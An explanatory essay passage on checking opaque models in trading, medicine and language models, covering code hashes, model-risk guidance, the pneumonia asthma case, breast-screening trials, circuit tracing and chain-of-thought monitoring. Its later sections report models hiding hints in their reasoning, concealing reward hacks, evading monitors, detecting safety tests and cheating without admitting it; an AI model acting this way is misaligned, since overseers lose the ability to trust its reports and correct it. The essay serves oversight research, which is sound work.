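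No court has tested these allegations. In a December 2023 filing against Two Sigma, Wu's lawyers said that he had performed at an exceptionally high level and that the firm had defamed him. He was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges, and no arrest or verdict had been reported by early December 2026. That autumn, Two Sigma was considering selling a minority stake to settle a long-running dispute between its founders, according to Hedgeweek's *Two Sigma explores stake sale amid founders’ governance dispute*. West Side Spirit describes the dispute as unrelated to the Wu case.

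### Checking a model nobody can explain

An explanation of the strategy would have helped even less at Two Sigma than at AXA Rosenberg. Reviewers could have fully understood each model they approved, but the version that later traded was different.

A simple check could have caught the changes. A program can compute a short code, called a hash, from all of a model's settings, and a change to any of them will almost certainly produce a different hash. If the firm records the hash when it approves a model and compares it with the live model's hash every night, it learns of any change by the next morning. This works only if the people who can change the model can't also change the record. The firm could also compare the models' forecasts, since two supposedly independent models shouldn't agree almost all the time.

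Neither check requires anyone to know why a model works, so they are as useful for an opaque neural network as for a momentum rule. But they wouldn't have caught AXA Rosenberg's error, which was already in the code when the firm approved it. Finding that kind of error takes a test with a known right answer, like the portfolio whose volatility should have been 20.2 per cent.

Inscrutable models are harder to test this way. A tester can work out by hand which stocks the momentum rule should buy, but nobody can work out what a large neural network should forecast without running it. If a programmer accidentally feeds it last month's prices in the wrong order, the forecasts may not look unusual. Models that people understand are easier to test, whether or not the explanation makes the edge more likely to be real.

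Most of a trading system lies outside the forecasting model. Engineers can check the data, units, position limits and optimizer without explaining any forecast. AXA Rosenberg's error was in one of these parts, so checking the code could have caught it even if the firm's signals had been completely unexplained. The firm missed the error although anyone could understand its signals.

### Who has to do the checking

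The SEC faulted AXA Rosenberg's research centre for having no reasonable procedures to ensure that the model controlled risk as the firm claimed. It treated the lack of checks on the code as both a technical failure and a breach of the rule requiring US investment advisers to have written compliance policies.

This worried lawyers at Cadwalader, a firm that advises financial companies. Their *Quantitative Investment Models and Compliance Policies and Procedures* (2011) argues that the SEC had extended the rule to cover work outside the usual skills of compliance staff, and had given advisers little guidance on how to obey it. The lawyers write that it isn't clear what compliance staff can add to developing a complex model.

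They are right that a compliance officer probably couldn't have found the missing conversion, but the officer can insist that someone other than the original programmers check the code, and can ask for the results. Cadwalader's own advice to firms is similar, and includes periodic audits and clear responsibility for each major risk.

Written procedures can fail too. AXA Rosenberg already had a policy requiring staff to tell senior managers about any breakdown in risk controls that caused a loss of $25,000 or more. The people who knew about the error didn't follow it, because Rosenberg, who had built the model, told them not to. The firm needed someone with access to the code who didn't report to him.

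### What bank supervisors require

US bank supervisors have asked for both understanding and verification since 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued model-risk guidance known as SR 11-7. It covered how banks develop and use models, how they validate them, and the policies and controls around them. Validation, which means checking that a model works as intended, had three core elements:

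- **Conceptual soundness.** The bank should examine whether the model's design, assumptions and data make sense for its purpose.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** The bank should keep checking that the model works as intended. This includes confirming that the code is correct, that only approved people can alter it, and that there is a record of every change.
- **Outcomes analysis.** The bank should compare the model's forecasts with what actually happened.

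AXA Rosenberg's strategy could have passed a review of its conceptual soundness, and an outcomes analysis based on returns alone would have taken far too long to expose the error. Ongoing monitoring is the element of SR 11-7 that addresses the faults at both firms, but the guidance was for banks, so it didn't apply to either.

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which they expect to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). They also withdrew separate guidance on credit-scoring models and on models that detect money laundering (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026).

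The new guidance is less forceful in one respect. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance*, supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but only when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. This lets banks concentrate on the models that could do the most harm. It may also make it easier for them to put off dull work like checking unit conversions, which seems unimportant until there is an error.

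The guidance also excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own. It applies to other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. So it covers a neural network that predicts which borrowers will default, but not a language model that writes a bank's reasons for refusing a loan. The agencies plan to ask for information on AI models, including the excluded kinds.

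In a 2025 paper, the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, proposed, among other nonbinding suggestions, that financial regulators worldwide could accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the firm manages the risks properly. This is sensible as long as someone also checks where the better performance comes from, since even Two Sigma's 14 altered models gained clients far more money than they lost.

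## The pneumonia-risk model and the argument over explanation in medicine

A model can be dangerous even when its code is correct and its predictions are accurate. In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. One model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015).

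The pattern in the data was real. Pneumonia is especially dangerous for people with asthma, so hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than average. They also tend to seek help sooner, according to Caruana's slides *Transparent ML* (2017). A hospital that sent them home because of the model's prediction would have taken away the care that was keeping them alive.

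### Why the most accurate model lost

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. Researchers measured accuracy by the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than one who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5. On one set of patients, the neural network scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that gives each fact about a patient a weight and adds them up. On another set, the network led by only about 0.02.

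The asthma rule came from a third method, which was less accurate than the neural networks but produced if-then rules that anyone could read. The team assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern from the same patients. They could have fixed that, for example by removing asthma from the data, but they couldn't know what else the networks had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received extra care, and a network would recommend sending them home too. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that weight by hand.

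Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets with a newer kind of readable model. It has a separate term for each fact about the patient, plus ten terms for pairs of facts, and adds them all up:

log-odds of death = baseline + age term + asthma term + … + pair terms

A doctor can look at each term as a graph and change it. Suppose a patient's predicted risk is 10 per cent without the asthma term. An asthma term of −0.5 lowers the risk to 6.3 per cent. Setting the term to zero returns the risk to 10 per cent, and changing it to +0.5 raises the risk to 15.5 per cent.

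The new model found the asthma pattern again. It also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as signs of lower risk, probably for similar reasons. Nobody had noticed this in the 1990s. Caruana believes the old neural network had learned such patterns too, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. If so, the team was right to worry about what else the network had learned.

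Making the model readable also didn't reduce its accuracy in this case. On 4,352 patients it hadn't trained on, its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, an opaque method that combines the votes of many decision trees.

### Why testing on more patients would not have helped

Researchers usually test a model by measuring its accuracy on patients whose records they set aside before training. This test could not have revealed the asthma problem. Suppose 5 per cent of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20 per cent would die at home. The test patients came from the same hospitals and received the same care as those in the training data, so a model that predicts 5 per cent will look accurate, and correcting the prediction to 20 per cent will make it look worse. But if hospitals follow the uncorrected model and send 1,000 asthma patients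 home, 200 will die instead of 50.

The model predicted patients' risk of death with their usual care, but the hospital needed to know their risk without it. More records of the same kind wouldn't have shown this, because hardly any asthma patients went home. López de Prado warns investors against similarly confusing correlation with cause, but an investor who only wants a forecast can often ignore the difference.

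Readers of the model noticed the problem only because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. They might have missed an equally harmful pattern that sounded sensible. For example, the model's risk score jumps at about age 67. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement or a change of insurance could explain the jump, but admit they can't tell whether it is real. They also warn that the graphs show correlations and that adding another feature to the model can change them. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) proposes using this effect to repair the asthma term by adding a feature closely related to asthma and retraining the model, which would then probably learn that asthma itself raises the risk.

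Neural networks also allow some inspection of this kind. A tester could give the network the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and compare the predictions. A computer could do this for all 46 facts in the dataset and all 1,035 pairs of them. Someone would still have to look through the results and recognise which were dangerous.

### Breiman's case for accuracy first

Leo Breiman, a statistician who had spent 13 years as a consultant, thought his profession cared too much about readable models. In *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001), he estimated that 98 per cent of statisticians start by assuming a mechanism that produced the data, then draw conclusions from the fitted model. He objected that those conclusions describe the model's mechanism, which may differ from nature's. If a researcher picks five variables out of 30, there are about 140,000 possible regressions,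 and many may fit almost equally well but imply that different variables matter.

One of his examples used records of 155 hepatitis patients, of whom 32 had died. Predicting that everyone survives would be wrong 20.6 per cent of the time. Logistic regression was wrong 17.4 per cent of the time, and a random forest 12.3 per cent. The regression identified two variables as the most important, but a regression on only those two was wrong 22.9 per cent of the time, worse than predicting that everyone survives. The forest identified two others, and either one alone brought the error down to 14.3 per cent.

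The difference in accuracy is only about eight patients, so it is modest evidence for forests. The regression's choice of variables is more worrying, because a doctor could have read it easily and drawn the wrong conclusion about the disease. Breiman's advice was to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why".

In a reply the journal printed, the statistician David Cox pointed out that people often need predictions for conditions quite different from those in the data. He gave the example of how many cancers the United States would avoid by cutting medical X-rays by a tenth. He thought such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. He conceded that a purely empirical approach can be better when conditions stay the same, giving as one example short-term economic forecasting, which is close to what Medallion does.

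Breiman agreed that scientific knowledge should help to build the model when the data address a question only indirectly, as in the pneumonia case. The theory behind his methods assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, which stops being true as soon as a hospital uses a model to decide which patients to admit.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people often accept opaque models for no good reason. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that when the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as age or blood pressure, simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent. Being able to interpret the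 results mattered much more than the choice of algorithm, because it helped the team find errors in the data.

Her best-known example is COMPAS, a secret commercial model that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, but a model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, is about as accurate. COMPAS's length also makes mistakes more likely. If clerks have a 1 per cent chance of entering each answer wrongly, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error.

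Rudin also opposes the common compromise of keeping the opaque model and building a second one to explain it. If the second model always matched the first, nobody would need the first. If it matches 90 per cent of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user can't tell which. Even when the two models agree, they may do so for different reasons. Because criminal history is correlated with race, the second model could attribute a prediction to race even if the original never used race. Explanations of image models often highlight the part of a picture that influenced the result, but Rudin shows a picture of a dog for which the highlighted areas supporting "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same.

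The pneumonia results support Rudin, since the readable model did at least as well as the opaque ones in the same test. They also suggest that Breiman's comparison was partly unfair to readable models, because he had only older ones to compare with his forests. But Rudin's argument is weaker for images, because a single pixel of a breast X-ray means nothing by itself. She accepts that deep learning has brought large gains with images and that readability is harder to define for them, though she thinks designers can build in some of it without losing accuracy.

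Even a model built from ordinary medical records can have too many terms to read. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, with over 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. It was about as accurate as the best opaque model, but its terms produced far too many graphs to examine, so they showed only the six most important terms for each of three patients. The thousands of terms they didn't discuss could easily have included a harmful one.

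### London's comparison with drugs

The philosopher Alex London argues that doctors often trust treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand how lithium stabilises mood, though they have used it for decades. Doctors have also harmed patients by acting on convincing explanations. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to try to prevent it, and they developed it more often than people who didn't take the supplements.

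London therefore wants developers to test each system for a specific task, in trials against standard care, and he thinks a general preference for readable but less accurate models would lead to more deaths. In his view, the pneumonia network was right about who was likely to die under existing practice, and the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed a hospital bed. This describes the problem better than calling the model biased, but the team recognised the danger only because another model was readable.

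Using a trial to find the asthma rule would also have led to the deaths of some asthma patients who were sent home, and the trial might still have missed the problem. Suppose 10 per cent of the patients have asthma, and using the model lowers the death rate by 2 percentage points among the other patients but raises it by 10 points among those with asthma. Among 1,000 patients, it would prevent 18 deaths and cause 10. The trial would show eight fewer deaths overall, and hospitals might adopt the model. Comparing patients with and without asthma could reveal the harm, but researchers would have to think of making that comparison.

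The comparison with drugs has another weakness. A pill has the same ingredients every year, whereas a software company can replace its model with a version that was never in the trial. London allows for this by asking for regular checks once a system is in use.

### A trial of AI in breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial did roughly what London recommends. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. The software, Transpara, is a convolutional neural network, a type widely used for images, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. It scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and, according to Lund University, marked suspicious areas. *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, from AusDoc, reports that one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and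 two read those scored 10. In the other group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The detection rates in the table's first row come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

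| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44 per cent less reading to do. The trial was designed to show that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20 per cent. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. So the trial narrowly met this goal but didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, and AusDoc's headline overstates the result.

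The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but most of it came from finding more cancers at screening. Even if the number missed had stayed at 1.76, finding 6.4 cancers would have raised sensitivity to about 78 per cent. Some of the extra cancers may never have caused harm. The European panel considers this unlikely to be the main reason more were found, because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

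Even so, this is good evidence that a screening programme can use the software safely without knowing how it arrives at its scores. It is not evidence that the software could work alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* similarly finds a strong case against opaque systems that act by themselves, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

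Newer trials are testing other uses. ScreenTrustMRI studied women whose mammograms looked clear but whom AI had rated as high-risk. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that those who had an additional MRI scan had less than a fifth of the rate of "early detection failure". This kind of study avoids the pneumonia problem because it measures what happens when doctors act on a prediction. England began a larger screening trial at 30 sites in November 2026, according to The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

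### Do explanations improve doctors' decisions?

Recent experiments suggest that explanations often help doctors a little. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with an average accuracy of 79.9 per cent when they saw only an AI's predictions and 82.7 per cent when they also saw explanations. But only 34 of them did better with explanations, while 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same.

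The form of the explanation also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes a randomised experiment in which radiologists made 2,020 assessments. Step-by-step explanations from a language model raised accuracy by 12.2 per cent over no AI help, and by 7.2 per cent over the model's diagnosis alone. Explanations comparing several possible diagnoses seem to have been no better than the diagnosis alone.

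The wider evidence is harder to interpret. A review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found that diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34 studies and did not change significantly in four. But many of these studies compared doctors before and after they received AI help. In one, accuracy rose from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent when doctors received a prediction and an explanation together, so the prediction alone may have caused the whole gain.

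The review also found that explanations increased doctors' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments. Greater trust is only good if doctors trust the right predictions. Suppose an AI is correct in 90 of 100 cases, and doctors accept 90 per cent of its answers when they see explanations instead of 70 per cent, whether or not the answers are right. They will accept 81 correct answers instead of 63, so their average accuracy will probably improve, but they will also accept nine wrong answers instead of seven. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, another review, therefore recommends calibrated reliance, in which doctors know when to trust a system and when to check or reject it. To find out whether explanations help with this, researchers need to report separately what doctors do when the AI is wrong.

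### How medicine differs from trading

Medallion's staff could learn within weeks whether their fund still had an edge, but the MASAI researchers had to wait up to two years after breast screening to count the cancers it had missed. Pneumonia kills much faster than breast cancer, so a hospital could learn quickly how the patients it sent home had fared, but it would have to put those patients at risk to find out.

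A trader can usually test a prediction without acting on it. If a model predicts that a share will rise, the price will show whether it was right even if the trader doesn't buy, and a small purchase will hardly change the result. This makes backtests possible. A hospital's treatment is meant to change the outcome, so its records can't show what would have happened if the same patient had been sent home. Trading comes closer to this problem when funds are large or hold similar positions, as in August 2007, when their own sales moved the prices they were trying to predict.

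The result of a good medical trial may stay useful for longer than a trading record, as long as the software, the scanners and the patients remain similar. Other traders can compete away an edge once they find it, but tumours don't change their appearance when radiologists start using new software.

Mistakes are also easier to limit in trading. Nick Granger at Man AHL could give an unexplained system a small part of a portfolio, and profits elsewhere could make up for its losses. A hospital can put fewer people at risk by starting with a small trial, but each patient wrongly sent home because of the model still faces the full danger. It is therefore reasonable to ask for more evidence before using an opaque model on patients than before trading a little money with one.

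## Language models that explain themselves

The neural network in the pneumonia project gave a risk score without reasons, so the researchers had to guess what it had learned. A language model will give reasons when asked, but *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found that one such explanation didn't match what had happened inside the model.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked its small model Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. It answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. But inside the model, two calculations had run in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to get the sum's last digit, 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

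Carrying the 1 shows that 95 is right, but it is a false account of how the model got there. This matters to anyone who wants to predict the model's mistakes. A child who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85. If the model's rough estimate had been 101 instead of 92, the closest number ending in 5 would have been 105, an error that the schoolbook account gives no reason to expect.

Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learns the two skills separately. It learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learns to add by finding whatever internal method gives the right number. Its explanation is therefore a story, like the theories in the machine-written finance papers, but in this case researchers could check it.

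### How the researchers traced the sum

Each artificial neuron in a language model is usually involved in many unrelated tasks, so looking at single neurons reveals little. The Anthropic team therefore trained a second model to imitate parts of the first. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes the method in detail. This replacement model has 30 million "features", few of which are active at any one time. Many correspond to something a person can name, such as "ends in 9". For a given question, the researchers draw a graph of which features influenced which others, and delete the weak connections.

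Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another applies here, since the replacement model may not work like the original. The researchers treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model. For example, the feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when Claude was filling in the year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the correct year was 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model wrote 1998, which ends in 8 as the graph predicted.

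Some of the model's explanations are accurate. In one test, the prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and pain under her ribs. Claude suggested asking about her vision, and explained that she might have pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for pre-eclampsia were active in the model although the prompt hadn't mentioned the condition. When the researchers suppressed them, the model suggested asking about appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem. So the reason it gave was broadly the real one. But a doctor reading this explanation and the one about carrying the 1 couldn't have told from the text which was accurate.

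Tracing leaves a lot unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published the successes. Even in those, they write, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The graphs also take as given the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves from one word to another, so they don't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. A trace can refute a particular explanation, as it did with the carried 1, but using a trace to show that a model contains nothing dangerous is much harder, because the danger could be in the part the graph leaves out.

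### Planted hints

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can cause the answer, which an explanation written afterwards can't, so there is more hope that the reasoning reveals what the answer depends on.

Researchers often plant a hint to test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes one version of this test. Researchers record a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then ask again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a different, randomly chosen option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its written reasoning mentions the professor.

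Anthropic ran a test of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25 per cent of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39 per cent. Both models are long out of date, so the rates are mainly of historical interest, but they showed that readers could not assume a model's written reasoning disclosed what had influenced its answer.

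*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. The professor's opinion might lead a model to consider facts in favour of an option, and those facts might then determine its answer. This is a fair point about what the test measures, but someone who reads the reasoning to find out what influenced a decision still won't learn about the professor. Other researchers, whose work *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews, alter the reasoning itself by cutting it short, rewording it or inserting mistakes. If deleting half the reasoning doesn't change the answer, that half probably had little effect on it.

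Hint tests often use questions that a model can answer without writing anything. Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued that hard problems are different. A model of the usual design passes information through a fixed number of layers for each word it produces, so a long enough series of steps has to go through the text, much as most people need paper for long division. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested this on eleven models and found that it generally holds. The test separates two quantities:

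share of answers with a hidden influence = share that follow the hint × share of those that conceal it

Suppose a model follows an easy hint 60 per cent of the time and does not mention it in half of those cases. The hint's influence is then hidden in 30 per cent of its answers. If another hint is so hard to decode that the model follows it only 10 per cent of the time, the figure falls to 5 per cent, even though the model still fails to mention the hint in half the cases where it follows it. This may partly explain the trend, because the study found no correlation between how much a model needed its written reasoning and how often it mentioned the hint.

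*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports cases in four smaller models where the written reasoning was necessary for the answer but still didn't reveal what a monitor needed to know. Task difficulty gives some protection, but a developer can't rely on it alone.

### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

Developers improve models by rewarding good results, but models sometimes earn the reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. For example, a model might write a program that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. The model may openly describe the shortcut in its reasoning, so developers may be tempted to penalise any reasoning that mentions one.

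Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report, describes a small training run in which such a penalty reached the model's written reasoning. No production model came from this run. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms became 61 per cent less frequent during training. But features of the solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26 per cent more common, and the share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

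If the number of hacks also rose by 26 per cent, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The reasoning would have mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the later 126, so someone who read only the reasoning would have seen a modest improvement, even though unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions.

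Developers have also done this by accident. Anthropic exposed about 8 per cent of one model's chains of thought to the system that calculated its rewards, and the same error affected two other models before anyone noticed, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. OpenAI made a similar mistake but presented evidence that this hadn't damaged its ability to monitor the models, and an outside reviewer at Redwood Research mostly agreed. These faults resemble the missing conversion at AXA Rosenberg. A simple check of what data the reward code could read would have revealed them, but an explanation from the model would not have.

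*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models specifically to make their written reasoning more useful to a monitor worked, even in models where that reasoning had already deteriorated. The paper leaves open how well the gains would survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion.

### Harder problems with less visible reasoning

In March 2026, OpenAI described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor but warned that this might not last. Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it acknowledged "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use the model's reasoning. Google also found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, although the reasoning was still legible and informative.

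The UK's AI Security Institute tested models on maths problems that they had to solve without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site iFeng (2026). No model the institute had tested before could solve problems that would take such a student more than about six minutes. This weakens the argument that hard reasoning has to appear in the text, because models can now do much more of it without writing it out.

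The institute also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models leave content out without being told to. In simulated tests with a monitor that saw only the models' actions, recent models got past it more often than older ones did. In the technical report on this work, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties oversight relies on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

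Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied what makes a model's written reasoning easier or harder to monitor at OpenAI (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*). They found that models with lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, reason better without writing out their steps. (A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely words.) Developers lower perplexity to make models more capable, so they can't easily avoid this side effect. Some changes to a model's design have the same result, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. Wang and colleagues rightly call their two measures imperfect, since a model that can solve a problem without writing isn't necessarily hiding anything. But they expect reasoning to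 become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

Davies and Bearman list five conditions for monitoring to work. The model must need its written reasoning, the text must be readable, it must reflect the real computation, the monitor must notice the harmful behaviour, and reading the text must reveal something that watching the model's actions would not. If each condition held in 90 per cent of dangerous cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in only about 59 per cent (0.9⁵).

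Davies and Bearman also checked what three leading developers disclose about these conditions. Each of the five measures they propose has appeared in at least one developer's reports, but no developer publishes all five, and most of the figures come from private tests that outsiders can't repeat. The public is in much the same position as someone reading about Medallion's returns. Davies and Bearman want independent evaluators to have access to the raw reasoning, which would be closer to letting an unrelated firm value the fund's assets.

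### Amodei, Nanda and Hendrycks on looking inside

If written reasoning becomes less informative, developers will need other evidence more, and researchers disagree about whether a model's internals can provide it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges that the strategies models learn "arrive inscrutable to us". Anthropic also keeps Claude's numerical settings private, so outsiders can't trace the model's computations without the company's help.

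Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for this research in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes his statement that people are right to be concerned that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He argued that developers can't rule out dangerous tendencies such as deception by watching behaviour alone, because a deceptive model would behave well when watched. He added that the law requires an explanation for some decisions, such as whether to grant a mortgage. He hoped that by 2027 researchers could examine a model with something like a brain scan and reliably find most of its problems.

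Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that current interpretability tools make errors and leave parts of a model unexplained, so a search that finds no deception doesn't prove there is none. He doesn't trust behavioural tests alone either, and recommends using both, with interpretability as one of several layers of defence. Later that year his team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards whatever methods help with specific safety problems.

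The benefit of layering monitors depends on whether they miss the same actions. Suppose one monitor reads the model's reasoning and misses 30 per cent of dangerous actions, and another examines its internals and misses 40 per cent. If their misses are unrelated, only 12 per cent of dangerous actions get past both. If the second monitor misses everything the first one does, the figure stays at 30 per cent. Medallion needed nearly uncorrelated bets for the same reason.

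Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, is more sceptical of tracing mechanisms. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he and Laura Hiscott argue that years of effort have produced few useful results, and that a huge network may be too complex to compress into an explanation a person can follow. They prefer to work from the top down, finding broad patterns of activity that correspond to something like honesty and using them to monitor or steer the model. Renaissance's researchers similarly used patterns in market data without always knowing what caused them.

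Hendrycks and Hiscott have a strong case against waiting for a complete explanation, especially since the best tracing work in 2025 succeeded on about a quarter of prompts. But a partial explanation can still be useful. Nagel's showed that a large model of stock returns wasn't learning what its makers thought, and the addition study did something similar on a smaller scale. Neither result much supports Amodei's hope for a scan that can clear a model. Nanda's more modest use of internal evidence seems closest to what the tools can do. As of December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that no other method can yet fully replace readable reasoning.

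### Test results and trading records

A developer might instead judge a model as Renaissance judges a signal, by its record. If a model fails at a rate of *p* per conversation, the chance of no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the developer can be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.03 per cent. But if people have ten million conversations with the model a day, that rate would still allow 3,000 failures a day.

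Even this assumes that the tests resemble real use. Lo's fund that sold crash insurance looked excellent only because no severe crash came. A language model could similarly answer millions of ordinary questions well without anyone learning how it behaves when it has access to a company's systems and a difficult goal it could reach by breaking the rules.

Safety testers can invent such situations, much as Lo's investors could run a fund on invented prices. A trading rule makes the same trades on invented prices as it would on identical real ones, but a language model may respond to signs that the situation is artificial. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI has found that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested.

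Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of real cases, but recognises 80 per cent of tests and always behaves well in the ones it recognises. Testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.4 per cent. If the next version misbehaves in 4 per cent of real cases but recognises 95 per cent of tests, they will measure 0.2 per cent. The measured rate has halved even though the real rate has doubled. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests in much the same way.

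Trading results can also be judged without relying on the model. Medallion's account balance goes up or down whatever its signals mean, whereas a language model often produces both the work and the only description of how it did it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026, all five cheated and most didn't admit it when asked. The SEC's examiners had the same problem when they relied on Madoff's answers. They should have checked outside records, and the nearest equivalent for a language model is a log of its actions, provided the model can't alter it.

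In other ways, language models are much easier to study than markets. Researchers can give a model the same problem a thousand times, change one word, or suppress a feature and see what happens, whereas nobody can rerun August 2007 without the first seller. Researchers can therefore test an explanation of a model within days instead of decades.

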